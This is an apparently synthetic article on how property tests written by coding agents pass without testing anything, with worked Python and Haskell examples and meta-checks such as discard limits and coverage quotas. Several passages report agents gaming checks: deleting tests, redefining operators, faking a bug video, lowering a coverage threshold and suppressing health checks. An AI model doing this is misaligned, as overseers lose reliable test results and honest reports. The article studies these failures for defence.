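# Checks on property tests written by coding agents: discard limits, boundary coverage, mutants, held-out references and separate authorship

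## How a property test written by an agent can pass without testing anything

Property-based testing checks software against a general rule instead of a handful of examples. An ordinary unit test fixes one input and one expected output, such as [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3] for a sorting function. A property-based test states a rule that must hold for every valid input, such as "the output is in ascending order", and a library generates the inputs, often a hundred or more per run. QuickCheck, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes published in 2000 for the language Haskell, popularized the technique. The most widely used library today is Hypothesis, for Python.

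Coding agents are language models that can read files, run commands and edit code. They now write such tests too, often for programs they have written themselves. The agent then supplies the rule, the inputs and the judgement of whether an output is right. A mistake in any of these can produce a test that passes whether or not the code works.

### Property, generator, oracle

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the general form. Take a program f that maps inputs from some set X to outputs. It usually accepts only part of X, and the condition that makes an input valid is the precondition, pre. The property P relates an input to the program's output on it. The claim under test is then:

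*for all x in X: if pre(x), then P(x, f(x))*

X is usually far too large to test every element, so the test tries a sample. The generator is the code that draws the sample, and it should draw only valid inputs. If it draws an invalid one, the test can throw it away (a discard) and have the generator draw another. The oracle is the code, usually an assertion, that takes one input and the program's output for it and determines whether the behaviour is acceptable.

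A run normally ends in a failure or a pass. It fails if the oracle rejects an input. The library then searches for a smaller input that still fails (Hypothesis calls this shrinking) and reports it as a counterexample. The run passes if the oracle accepts every input up to a set number, 100 by default in Hypothesis, so a pass means only that no sampled input broke the rule. A failure is more informative, but it doesn't prove there is a bug. It may be a false alarm, because the generator drew an invalid input or the agent tested a property the program was never meant to have.

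Property-based testing is effective when used well. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), cited in *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026), found across 40 Python projects that each property-based test detects roughly 50 times as many deliberately planted faults as the average unit test, even after controlling for how much code the tests execute. Agents can write effective property tests too. When the software-testing company Antithesis released Hegel, a family of libraries that brings Hypothesis to other languages, its announcement showed several bugs found by tests that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written. One test checked that decimal numbers stayed the same after being written in scientific notation and read back, and a Rust library failed it on zero. Another checked that converting text to title case a second time changed nothing. It failed on the German letter "ß", which became "SS" and then "Ss".

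### A search that never finds anything

Consider a function find(xs, x). It takes a list xs in ascending order and a value x, and it returns an index at which the list holds x, or −1 if there is none. It works by binary search: compare x with the middle element, drop the half of the list that cannot contain x, and repeat. An agent that has written find might test it like this, in Python with Hypothesis:

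```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()), st.integers())
def test_find(xs, x):
    assume(xs == sorted(xs))
    i = find(xs, x)
    if i != -1:
        assert xs[i] == x
```

The first line is the generator, which draws a random list of integers and, separately, a random integer. The call to `assume` enforces the precondition by discarding every draw with an unsorted list. The last two lines are the oracle, which checks that if `find` returned an index, the element there is `x`. Nothing in the test is false, and a hurried reviewer would probably approve it.

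Now put this in place of the binary search:

```python
def find(xs, x):
    return -1
```

The test passes because i is always −1, so Python never reaches the assertion. Drawing a million inputs instead of a hundred would not change this. The full property is that either i is a position in the list and xs[i] = x, or i = −1 and x does not occur in xs. The agent's version omits the condition that x does not occur in xs, so a function that returns −1 without searching the list satisfies it. This is a vacuous pass, in which the test reports success without making the intended comparison.

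Adding the missing half is easy (`else: assert x not in xs`), but it repairs only the oracle. The do-nothing `find` now fails only if some drawn list is sorted and contains x. A generator that draws the list and x independently from a wide range of integers rarely produces such a case, because all but the shortest random lists are usually out of order and most random values are absent from them. So the test can still pass vacuously with a correct oracle. The real binary search also correctly returns −1 on nearly all of these inputs, so the developer learns very little from a pass about whether `find` can locate a value that is in the list.

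*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, contains nearly the same problem in ordinary unit tests. One of its tasks concerns a function in the document manager paperless-ngx that applies rules to incoming mail. To check whether an agent's tests can detect a broken function, the benchmark replaces the function's whole body with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 had chosen a scenario in which all the messages had already been seen, and asserted that the result was 0, that the function had made no calls to the mailbox and that two messages remained. All of that stays true if the function does nothing. The reference solution used scenarios with visible effects, such as a deletion that reduces the mailbox from three messages to one, so its assertions fail when the body is replaced. Comprehensive tests with weak assertions were a recurring pattern among the top models' failures on this part of the benchmark.

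A sound test can also become vacuous later. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) describes a program that generated a table, along with 49 assertions that the table matched a hand-written one. The developers then deleted the hand-written table. After that, the assertions compared the program's output with itself, and all 49 still passed. The paper compares this to a known problem in model checking, the exhaustive verification of a system's possible states, where a rule of the form "if A then B" holds only because A never happens. The formula at the start of this section has the same form, so a generator whose inputs never satisfy pre makes it true of any program.

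### Four edits that silence a failing test

A test that starts out good can also end up testing nothing, because agents run their tests and revise them. Suppose an agent's first test draws sorted lists, often picks x from the list, and checks that find returns a correct index when x is present and −1 when it is absent. Suppose also that find has an off-by-one fault and never looks at the last element. The test fails, and Hypothesis shrinks the failure to xs = [0] and x = 0, for which find returns −1. The right repair is a small change to find, but four changes to the test would also make it pass.

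The agent can weaken the property to require only that any index returned holds x, which is the same oracle as in the first test above. Naziri and colleagues describe the same gap in a sorting test, where an oracle that checks only whether the output is in order accepts a quicksort that loses elements. To catch the lost elements, the property must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

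A property test can filter out the inputs that expose a bug. The line `assume(not xs or x != xs[-1])` discards every draw in which x equals the last element of xs, including every draw that would fail. Naziri and colleagues studied Agentic-PBT, a long prompt that directs a coding agent to write property tests, run them and report bugs. Its test of a PostgreSQL function discards any query the database server rejects, so it cannot detect a server that wrongly rejects a valid query. The test still found a wrong result in PostgreSQL, so a filter doesn't necessarily make a test worthless, but a filtered test cannot find bugs that occur only on the inputs it discards.

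Narrowing the generator has the same effect but is harder to detect. The agent draws only lists of two or more elements and picks x from all but the last. The excluded inputs are never generated, so none are discarded, and a limit on discards doesn't catch the problem. The maintainers of Hypothesis released a command that has Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) write tests with their library. They saw that models, even when no test had failed, tended to add needless restrictions, such as a maximum list length for a property that should hold at every length. The maintainers added an explicit instruction against this, which at best made it less common.

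The remaining edit is to loosen the oracle, the code that judges whether the property holds. The comment above the test can still state the property word for word. For instance, the agent might compute the "expected" answer with a second search routine copied from find, which misses the same element, so the two agree on every input. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, warns more generally that code which writes and reads its own data agrees with itself even when it is wrong, and recommends comparing it with code the agent did not write.

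A rule against editing a test after it fails would also block the right response to a false alarm. The Hypothesis maintainers ran their command on a date library whose `easter` function computes the date of Easter under several church calendars. The model wrote a test that the result is always a Sunday, and reported a bug when the test failed. There was no bug. The function computes Easter in the chosen calendar but always returns the date in the Gregorian one, where it need not fall on a Sunday, so the property needed weakening.

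False alarms are common enough that an agent has reason to suspect its own test. Agentic-PBT's developers reviewed 50 of the higher-ranked failures that their agent had reported as likely bugs and judged 28 to be real. Naziri and colleagues used the same prompt on databases, compilers and other harder targets, classified 30 failures from the resulting tests and found 9 real. The prompt also favours narrow tests. It tells the agent to prefer missing some valid inputs when a generator cannot both cover all of them and avoid invalid ones. This is sensible for someone who wants few false bug reports but a poor choice for someone who wants to know whether `find` works, and the edited test looks the same in either case.

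### What agents did when told to use a technique

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026), Dan Luu, a former verification engineer, tested whether naming a good technique in the prompt is enough. Luu had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a decoder in Rust for Zstd, a widely used compression format. The task came from an earlier comparison of programming languages, in which Luu gave agents the format's published specification but no internet access and no access to the scoring tests.

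The 26 prompt conditions differed in one added instruction, such as "Use QuickCheck" or "Use property-based testing", and one condition had no addition. Four other set-ups gave the agent a "skill", a prepared file of testing advice. Each condition had 160 runs, 80 at each of two effort levels. The measure was the share of runs whose decoder passed every hidden test.

No technique did far better than the others, and the condition with no instruction did well above average. Luu read through the runs and concluded that agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway inside whatever framework the prompt named, or else followed the outward steps of a technique but missed the part that makes it useful.

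With QuickCheck, every agent used the library, but 63 of the 160 runs checked only one property. One well-chosen property can catch more than five trivial ones, but these were mostly trivial. Luu calls them "smoke tests", which show little more than that the program runs. Agents told to use Hegel typically finished the decoder, ran ordinary tests, read the library's documentation and then added one to four simple property tests. With Hegel's official skill, agents wrote more tests and the cost rose by 26% at medium effort and 41% at the higher setting, but correctness did not improve. Most of the extra tests checked that malformed input doesn't crash the decoder, or that data survives a round trip where it was likely to anyway.

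Metamorphic testing checks whether the output changes as expected when the input changes in a known way. It led to some sensible properties; for example, inserting a skippable block of data between two parts of a file should not change the decoded result. But agents rarely made mistakes in the areas those properties covered.

The inputs were often worse than the properties. A compressed file has a strict structure that random bytes almost never match, so a test that feeds random bytes to a decoder runs only a few branches that reject bad input. In the condition that asked for fuzzing, which means running a program on large amounts of random data, only 10 of 160 runs generated random inputs with the proper structure. Five of those 10 found real bugs. The sample is small, but it suggests that poor inputs held the agents back more than the technique did.

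The clearest example of an input that makes its own test useless is a palindrome. A Zstd encoder and decoder have to handle certain streams of bits in opposite orders, and agents often got the reversal wrong. They also tested it with data that reads the same forwards and backwards, so a decoder that reverses the stream gives the same result as one that doesn't. In one run, the agent identified the reversal as risky, derived the expected behaviour independently and audited its own code, but still missed the fault because its test input was a palindrome. Zstd can also split data into four streams, and some agents tested this with four identical streams, which hide any mix-up between them.

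Two of the techniques are meant to supply an independent judgement, but the agents mostly omitted the independent part. Differential testing runs the same inputs through separate implementations and compares the answers. Of the 160 runs, 135 included something that could be called differential testing, but none included two full implementations. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, agents tended to write the same code twice, with the same bug in both. The condition finished third from last on correctness. Mutation testing plants faults in the program to see whether the tests detect them. Agents told to use it wrote normal tests and altered a few things, but only rarely carried out actual mutation testing.

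Proptest, another Rust library for property-based testing, did somewhat better. Its shrinking sometimes helped agents track down a fault. Every agent told simply to use "property-based testing" picked it, and both conditions scored well above average, though most of the tests were still uninteresting.

The experiment's results should be read with some caution. Luu presents the write-up as quick and half-baked, leaves out most of the experimental details and warns against reading much into the ranking. A couple of striking early results disappeared after Luu fixed errors in the set-up. The experiment covers only one task and one model in depth. The hidden tests score the decoder, so the findings about the agents' own tests come from Luu's reading of the runs, reported as counts in some places and general impressions in others.

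In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu repeated the task with a newer OpenAI model. It passed every hidden test in over 99% of runs at medium effort, compared with about 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer agents generated structured inputs when asked to fuzz, and the property-based libraries now led to the kind of tests they were designed for. It is impossible to say whether the better testing improved the decoders, since nearly all of them were already correct. On a much harder task, reimplementing the document converter Pandoc, many of the techniques did better than the condition with no instruction, but Luu treats the differences as tentative because each condition had only 25 runs. The figure of 63 in 160 therefore describes GPT-5.6 Sol and probably overstates the problem for the best current models, although a palindromic input can't reveal a reversal bug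 whichever model writes the test.

### Weak tests and deliberate cheating

An agent can write a test like the one in the find example in good faith, and people's test suites contain such tests too. In another developer's benchmark of programming languages, Luu found a test that recorded a pass in both branches of the `if` statement that decided the result, probably because of a copying error.

An agent can also cheat, getting its result in a way that it has reason to know defeats the task. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict their specifications, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. The shortcuts agents took included deleting tests and redefining an operator so that a comparison would come out true. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes an agent that was asked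 to prove it had found the change behind a bug. It produced a convincing video of the bug appearing, filmed in an artificial browser environment that it had built to fake the effect.

In *How I've been using Claude Code*, David MacIver, the creator of Hypothesis, describes work on Hegel, where the team required tests to execute 100% of the code. He discovered that Claude had at some point judged this impractical and lowered the threshold to 30%. The team then added a script that only lets the number of untested lines fall, and told agents not to edit it unless a human explicitly says so. Claude mostly complied, but still often marked code that was hard to test as exempt, which left that code untested. This could be called dishonest or merely lazy.

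Rates of outright cheating differ widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* found cheating in 0.8% of runs by GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% of runs by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same test. A low rate is good news about the agent's conduct, but you can't tell from it whether the agent's generator ever puts x in the list.

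### Five checks on the test itself

The agent's motive doesn't change how much evidence a passing test provides, so it is more useful to examine the test itself. A check that does this is called a meta-check, because it checks the test rather than the program. Five meta-checks are in use or under study, and each would apply to `find` differently.

- A discard limit fails the test if the run throws away too large a share of its inputs, as happens when `assume` waits for random lists to come out sorted.
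- Required boundary coverage fails the test unless the run included certain inputs at the edge of a range or category, such as an empty list or an x in the last position.
- Mutation testing makes copies of the program with one deliberate fault each, called mutants (the find that always returns −1 would be one), and demands that the tests fail on them.
- A held-out reference compares find's answers with those of a separate implementation that the developers trust and the agent cannot read.
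- Separate authorship has one agent write the properties from the specification and another write the code, so that a single misreading is less likely to end up in both.

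## Limits on discarded inputs

The `assume` line in the find test uses rejection sampling, which is the easiest way to give a property valid inputs. But if almost every draw fails the precondition, the test checks very few inputs, or none. A discard limit makes the test report an error when this happens.

If a fraction p of draws is valid, the discard rate is 1 − p. The first valid input arrives on draw k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) · p, so each valid input takes an average of 1/p draws, including (1 − p)/p discards. At p = 0.2, the discard rate is 80% and the test discards an average of four inputs for each valid one. Discards per valid input is the more useful measure when the discard rate is very high, because rates of 99% and 99.9% look similar but the second requires ten times as many draws.

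### What four libraries enforce

The limits below come from the source code of QuickCheck, from Hypothesis' *API Reference*, from Hegel's *HealthCheck* page for Rust and from the user guide to jqwik, a library for Java.

| Library | Default limit | What happens beyond it | How a test can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickCheck | 10 discards per accepted input | Stops with "Gave up!", which doesn't count as a success | The property sets its own ratio |
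| Hypothesis | "Too many"; the documentation gives no number | Raises the health check `filter_too_much` | One line of settings on the test |
| Hegel | "Too many"; the documentation gives no number | Raises the health check `FilterTooMuch` | One argument on the test |
| jqwik | 5 inputs tried per input checked | Reports the property as a failure | One argument on the test method |

QuickCheck and jqwik calculate their discard limits differently. QuickCheck compares discards with accepted inputs. With its default of 100 accepted inputs, it gives up at 1,000 discards, so it tolerates an acceptance rate p as low as about 1/11. According to its guide, jqwik compares all inputs tried with those checked, so the lowest p it tolerates is 1/5.

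The libraries also differ in whether a discarded input counts toward the test's number of tries. In QuickCheck and Hypothesis it doesn't. In Hypothesis, for example, a test that assumes an integer is even runs roughly 200 times to get its 100 valid inputs. jqwik's default of 1,000 tries includes discards, so a property right at the discard limit gets 200 checks where its author may have expected 1,000.

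QuickCheck's `quickCheck` function prints the outcome but doesn't return it, so a script that checks only whether the program crashed will count both "Gave up!" and outright failures as passes. `quickCheckResult` returns the outcome so that the script can inspect it.

Hypothesis documents the `filter_too_much` health check as a performance warning, but adds that such problems can make testing less rigorous than the developer expects. It also had a setting for the minimum number of accepted inputs, which it disabled because the setting overlapped with the health check. Hypothesis still checks for tests that accept no inputs at all. In a 2016 example from its *how many tests*, a test that contains `assume(False)` fails with an `Unsatisfiable` error. A test that accepts only a few inputs can escape this check. Debian's *test_core.py*, part of the test suite of an older Hypothesis release, asserts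 that a run makes at most ten times as many calls as the examples requested. With the health check switched off, a test in that release that requested 100 examples could therefore stop after 1,000 calls having accepted only a handful of inputs.

### A generator that meets the limit with trivial lists

The find test shows what a discard limit misses. Suppose a simplified generator picks a length from 0 to 5, each equally likely, and fills the list with distinct random integers. (Hypothesis draws lengths differently and tries to avoid inputs like those it has discarded, so its figures would differ.) A list of n distinct values has n! equally likely orders, and only one is ascending, so the chance that the list is sorted is 1/n!.

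| Length | Chance that the list is sorted | Share of accepted lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 18.4% |
| 3 | 1/6 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 1/24 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1/120 | 0.3% |

Averaged over the six lengths, the precondition accepts 45% of the lists, or 1.2 discards per accepted input, which is well within both numerical limits. But 74% of the accepted lists have length 0 or 1, and only about 8% have three or more elements. A binary search on a one-element list stops after one comparison, so a `find` that then searches the wrong half would behave correctly on most of these inputs.

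Allowing longer lists barely helps. With lengths from 0 to 20, the generator discards about 6.7 lists for each one it keeps, which exceeds jqwik's limit but not QuickCheck's. Lists with at most one element still make up 74% of those accepted, because almost none of the longer lists are sorted.

If the length is fixed at 5, the generator discards 119 lists for each one it keeps, and QuickCheck would typically give up after accepting about eight. Those eight lists would probably test a binary search better than a hundred lists from the generator that met the limit, which on average include fewer than one of length 5. A discard limit measures how many draws it took to find the surviving inputs, and only indirectly how well they test the code. If draws are fast, a developer can reasonably accept 119 discards per input.

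### Preconditions that generated inputs never satisfy

A limit is much better at catching a generator that cannot satisfy the precondition at all. One example comes from *PROGRESS* (Mo, Ulfat and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote jqwik properties for methods in 25 Java systems. (jqwik's current guide says that coding agents are not supposed to use the library, and each run prints a line telling them to ignore its results.) One property was that a cookie keeps its name when a program converts it from a JSON object to text and back. The precondition required the object to have a field called "name", but the generator built objects with a single field whose key was a random string of letters. All 1,000 objects that jqwik tried failed the precondition, so the test compared no names. A generator that always added the field would have fixed this.

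Mo and colleagues also collected 150 properties for which jqwik needed more than ten attempts to satisfy the first precondition. Given three minutes on each, jqwik satisfied all the preconditions for 18 of them, and their own tool, PROGRESS, did so for 70. PROGRESS treats the preconditions as a search problem. A candidate that satisfies k of T preconditions scores T − k + 1, an input that breaks the property scores 0, and the tool evolves new candidates from those with low scores. It satisfied the preconditions of the cookie property 5,100 times. Neither tool could satisfy the preconditions of a CSV parser property, which required a non-empty list of column names and text that parsed into at least one row, because partial progress on such a rigid format gives the search little guidance.

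Those 150 properties were selected to be hard, so the rate of 18 in 150 doesn't show how often ordinary tests have this problem. The best-known estimate is from hardware verification, where engineers use model checking to prove rules about a chip design. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001) that, in their experience at IBM, about 20% of formulas passed trivially in the first verification runs of a new design, and that a trivial pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment. Their remedy was to ask for a witness with each pass, an example in which the formula holds for a non-trivial reason. The figure is old, summarizes experience rather than a controlled count, and covers formulas written by human engineers rather than agents. It does suggest that the problem is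 common even when specialists write the rules.

A simple precaution is to try each generator briefly before relying on it. Bauer, Glock and Pinzger (2026), in *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics*, did this with EvoSuite-PBT, a tool that derives properties from Java code without a language model. For each path through a method, the tool works out which inputs follow that path and what the method returns, then makes one property. It builds simple bounds on one input, such as x ≥ 0, into the generator and turns more complicated conditions into filters, some of which reject almost every input. For example, one path through a bank-account method requires the amount withdrawn to equal the balance exactly, and two independently drawn decimal numbers rarely match.

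EvoSuite-PBT runs each property for ten tries and drops it if it fails. On a benchmark of arithmetic methods, this removed 1,046 of 5,142 properties, most of them because the filter rejected too many draws. On 11 real-world projects, it removed 20,260 of 20,745, but 18,002 of those failures came from invalid string generators rather than filtering, and a single method accounted for 9,386 of the properties. The loss was smaller when counted by method. Of the 274 methods that had at least one property before the trial, 198 still had one afterwards.

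Ten tries are also too few to show that a generator will work in a longer run. Of the 4,096 arithmetic properties that survived the ten-try trial, 860 failed in the later evaluation at 200 tries, mostly by exceeding a four-second timeout. Dropping a bad property leaves the behaviour it was meant to check untested, so a team that trials an agent's tests should send the failures back for repair. Otherwise the agent could pass by submitting properties only for the easy cases.

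### When filtering has to fail

For some preconditions, filtering is impractical however long the developer is willing to wait. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by how the work grows with the size of the input. Filtering is practical only if 1/p, the average number of draws per usable input, grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³. If p shrinks exponentially, slightly larger inputs will always exceed any fixed discard limit. For sorted lists, 1/p grows even faster than exponentially, and at length 10 the generator needs an average of 3,628,800 draws per usable list.

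Filtering also requires a program that checks whether each input meets the precondition, and that can be the harder job. For example, a filter that keeps only satisfiable formulas for testing a logic solver would have to solve each formula first.

In both examples, the generator can easily avoid discards by building inputs that are valid from the start. For a sorted list, it can draw any list and sort it. For a satisfiable formula, it can pick values for the variables, then write random clauses that each contain at least one term those values make true. This method can produce any satisfiable formula in the usual clause form, without solving any. More generally, Yu and colleagues prove that a precondition has an efficient generator exactly when it is possible to draw a certificate, which is evidence that an input is valid, and then build a random input around it. In the find test, the natural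 certificate for "x is in the list" is an index i, so the generator draws the sorted list xs, draws i, and sets x = xs[i].

They also prove that, given standard assumptions, some preconditions have no efficient generator. For example, it is easy to check whether two different strings have the same value under a cryptographic hash function, but a generator that produced such pairs efficiently would break the hash function. Even with efficient generators for condition A and condition B, no general method yields an efficient generator for "A and B", or for "not A". An agent that combines several reasonable conditions can therefore write a precondition for which no library could automatically build an efficient generator.

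In those cases the developer has to accept a slow generator or cover only some of the valid inputs. Yu and colleagues point out that covering only some inputs tests a different, weaker property, and they want developers to make that trade-off explicitly. They list structural checks like sortedness among the easier cases, since most checks that an input is syntactically well formed allow an efficient generator. So for much everyday code, a high discard rate means that nobody has written an efficient generator yet.

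But their definition of a complete generator is deliberately weak: every valid input must have a nonzero chance of appearing. The generator with lengths 0 to 5 meets this definition for sorted lists of up to five elements, but it still produces mostly lists with nothing to search.

### Meeting the limit with a bad test

An agent whose test fails because of too many discards has several quick fixes, and the quickest don't improve the inputs. One is to replace the `assume` line with an early return:

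```python
    if xs != sorted(xs):
        return
```

When the test returns early on an unsorted list, Hypothesis counts the run as passing, so the discard rate drops to zero. If the test draws 100 lists of five distinct values, the chance that none is sorted is (119/120)^100, or 43%. In that case, the test would report 100 passing inputs without ever calling `find`.

The remedy is to count how often the test reaches the comparison that matters, and fail the test if the count is too low. Hypothesis's `event` function labels runs and reports how many carried each label, and a few lines of code can turn such a count into a requirement. This also catches a fault that a discard limit misses. In the original find test, the only assertion sits behind `if i != -1`, so the count is zero for the `find` that always returns −1. The count must cover only the comparison that matters, because a tally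 of all assertions would also rise for `assert True`. An agent that maintains its own tally can also put the increment above the early return, where it counts runs that never reach the comparison.

Another quick fix is to move the precondition from `assume` into the generator with `.filter(...)`. Hypothesis then retries the draw several times within one test case before it discards the case. A code sketch by MacIver (2021) shows three attempts. With three attempts, the find generator with lengths 0 to 5 would discard 16% of its test cases instead of 55%, but the accepted lists would be as trivial as before. The change is legitimate, and Hypothesis recommends `.filter` as the more efficient form, but a numerical limit should therefore apply to individual draws. Hypothesis' statistics list test cases that needed a retried draw separately from invalid ones.

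An agent can also switch the warning off, as people do. *Add option to set suppress_health_check in pytest*, a change proposed for a project on GitLab, suppresses `filter_too_much` by default because a new version of Hypothesis had started failing the project's tests for filtering out too much data. The developer left a note to find out later why the tests filtered out so much. A settings file in Debian's source archive disables the same check for a whole test suite, in a profile named "slow".

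Hypothesis encourages developers to suppress a health check once they have evaluated the problem and judged it harmless, which is sensible for a fast generator with a low p. But an agent can suppress the check without evaluating anything. A team can require a person to approve such overrides, but a project-wide setting won't enforce that rule. In Hypothesis, settings on an individual test override the project's profile, and in jqwik, an annotation on the test method overrides the configuration file. The build therefore has to search the test code for overrides, using a check that the agent can't edit.

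Narrowing the generator can even look like the right repair. Suppose the agent stops drawing random lists and uses `xs = list(range(n))` with n at least 1, then picks x from the list. Every input is sorted, x is always present and the test discards nothing. It also reaches the important assertion every time. But in the list [0, 1, 2, …, n − 1] each value equals its own index, so this passes:

```python
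def find(xs, x):
    return x
```

The better repair also builds valid inputs directly, but from ordinary random lists:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()).map(sorted), st.data())
def test_find(xs, data):
    if xs and data.draw(st.booleans()):
        x = data.draw(st.sampled_from(xs))
    else:
        x = data.draw(st.integers())
    i = find(xs, x)
    if i == -1:
        assert x not in xs
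    else:
        assert 0 <= i < len(xs) and xs[i] == x
```

Sorting a list doesn't change its length, so if lengths were drawn evenly from 0 to 5, only a third of the lists would have fewer than two elements, compared with 74% under filtering. About half the runs on a non-empty list search for a value that is in the list. The `find` that returns −1 fails on the first such run, and the `find` that returns x fails as soon as a value differs from its index, as with xs = [5] and x = 5.

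Neither generator discards any inputs, so both pass even the strictest discard limit. To distinguish them, a check has to require particular kinds of input, such as a list whose values differ from their indices.

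## Required coverage of boundary cases

To require particular kinds of input, a test can sort its inputs into named classes and fail if any class appears too rarely. For `find`, six classes are a reasonable start: an empty list, a list with one element, x in the first position, x in the last position, x absent, and a list with duplicates. Most of these are boundary cases, where programs often fail. The faulty `find` that never checks the last element is still correct whenever x appears earlier in the list.

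The table compares two input generators. Both pick a list length from 0 to 5 with equal probability, fill the list with integers from −1,000 to 1,000 and sort it. The generator in the middle column draws x independently from the same 2,001 integers. The one in the right-hand column takes x from the list about half the time, like the repaired generator above.

| Class | x drawn independently | x often taken from the list |
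|---|---|---|
| Empty list | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| One element | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| x first | 0.04% | 19% |
| x last | 0.04% | 19% |
| x absent | 99.9% | 58% |
| Duplicates | 0.17% | 0.17% |

Even with x taken from the list, only one list in 600 contains a duplicate, which a reviewer reading the generator could easily overlook.

### How often random inputs miss a class

If each run independently has probability p of hitting a class, the probability that N runs all miss it is

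*(1 − p)^N*

At p = 1%, the default 100 runs miss the class 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one hit requires 299 runs. For small p, reaching 95% requires roughly 3/p runs.

Suppose every list has three elements and x comes from 2,001 integers. The list then contains x in about 0.15% of runs, so 100 runs never contain it about 86% of the time. A developer would need about 2,000 runs for a 95% chance of a single successful search. Choosing x from the list is far cheaper. For duplicates, the equivalent fix is to draw the elements from a small range at least some of the time: with only five possible values, 52% of three-element lists contain a repeat. (As before, the figures for Hypothesis would differ.)

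*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) proves that if a sample misses the critical event, no score computed on the sampled inputs can distinguish a program that lacks the rule for that event from a correct one. In the paper's experiments, language models used sampled data to write simulators of systems such as a cart on a track with a wall. On the one-dimensional tasks, whenever the sample missed the obstacle, the resulting simulator ignored it and still passed the acceptance test. A planner that relied on such a simulator drove the cart into the wall, and the cart stayed there.

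### Quotas that can fail a test

QuickCheck has three functions for measuring classes. `label` prints a table of how often each label occurred. `cover` sets a quota and prints a warning if the share falls below it. `checkCoverage` turns an unmet quota into a failure. In Haskell, part of the requirement for `find` could look like this, where `inputs` is the generator and `correct` the oracle:

```haskell
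prop_find = checkCoverage $ forAll inputs $ \(xs, x) ->
  cover 10 (null xs) "empty list" $
  cover 10 (not (null xs) && last xs == x) "x last" $
  correct xs x (find xs x)
```

Each `cover` line gives the quota in percent, the condition that defines the class and the name to print. Without the call to `checkCoverage`, the test would pass even if x were never last. The call is easy to leave out because `cover` used to fail tests by itself. According to the changelog of QuickCheck (2026), it did so from 2015 until 2018, when version 2.12 reduced it to a warning and introduced `checkCoverage`. The changelog also records two bugs in reporting classes that never occurred. In early versions `cover` gave no warning when coverage was 0%, and until 2024 the output left these classes out.

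A simple rule is to run 100 tests and compare the observed share with the quota, but this makes tests fail by chance. Arts, Gerdes and Kronqvist used such a rule with a commercial version of QuickCheck in *Requirements on automatically generated random test cases*. In one example, they draw whole numbers from 1 to 10 and require at least half to be 5 or more. The true share is 60%, but the run they print fails because only 46% of the numbers are 5 or more. This generator fails about 2% of the time, and one whose true share equals the quota fails nearly half the time.

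In the slides *Testing statistical properties*, Hughes argues that a test should never fail during a project's lifetime unless there is a bug, because developers delete flaky tests. Hughes therefore proposes an error probability of around one in a billion, which is practical because a test that needs more data can generate it.

`checkCoverage` works this way. It stops to evaluate the quotas after the planned number of tests and after 100, 200, 400, 800 and so on. At each stop, it takes the number of accepted tests n and the number of hits k for each class, and computes a Wilson score interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion:

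*( k/n + z²/2n ± z · √( (k/n)(1 − k/n)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )*

The default confidence setting is 1,000,000,000, meaning a one-in-a-billion risk of error, which makes z about 6.11. The default tolerance is 0.9. The outcome then depends on where the interval lies:

- If the lower bound is at least tolerance × quota for every class, and the planned tests have all run, the test passes.
- If the upper bound is below the quota for any class, the test fails with "Insufficient coverage".
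- Otherwise, QuickCheck continues to the next stop.

The tolerance is needed because no finite sample could settle whether a rate exactly equal to the quota is high enough. With it, a 10% quota requires a rate of only 9%. The evidence must still be strong, and a class needs 27 hits to pass a 10% quota after only 100 tests. A class that never occurs fails a 10% quota after 400 tests and a 1% quota after 6,400. In Hughes's examples, a fair coin with a 50% quota for heads needs 3,200 or 6,400 tosses to pass. A developer can keep runs short by aiming the generator at each class and setting the quota well below the rate at which the generator produces that class. For example, a class with a true rate of 20% typically passes a 10% quota after 400 tests.

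QuickCheck calculates coverage shares from accepted inputs only. The discard limit allows ten discards per accepted input, so a filter that discards inputs outside a rare class can raise that class's share up to elevenfold. Until version 2.15, a badly timed discard could also make a property wrongly fail under `checkCoverage`. QuickCheck's test suite now includes a property that discards one particular input to guard against this.

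All `cover` calls should come before any branching, because QuickCheck registers a quota only when a test reaches the call that sets it. If an agent puts the quota for "x last" inside a branch that runs only when x is in the list, and no generated list contains x, the quota is never set and the test passes.

### Classes, combinations and branches

Separate quotas can still leave some cases untested. In the table's right-hand column, 44% of the cases with x last are one-element lists, where x is also first. A generator could meet the quotas for "x first" and "x last" using only one-element lists, without ever producing a longer list with x last.

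Combinatorial testing deals with this by requiring combinations of features. *Do Judge a Test by its Cover* (Goldstein, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) defines t-way coverage as the share of all permissible combinations of t feature values that appear in at least one test. Four true-or-false parameters give 16 possible inputs, but five well-chosen inputs include every combination of values for every pair of parameters. The paper cites a study of a distributed database at NASA in which 93 of 100 known failures depended on the interaction of two parameters, and the other seven on the interaction of at most six parameters. For `find`, the features could be the length of the list (none, one or more), the position of x and whether the list has duplicates. Impossible pairs, such as an empty list with x first, are excluded.

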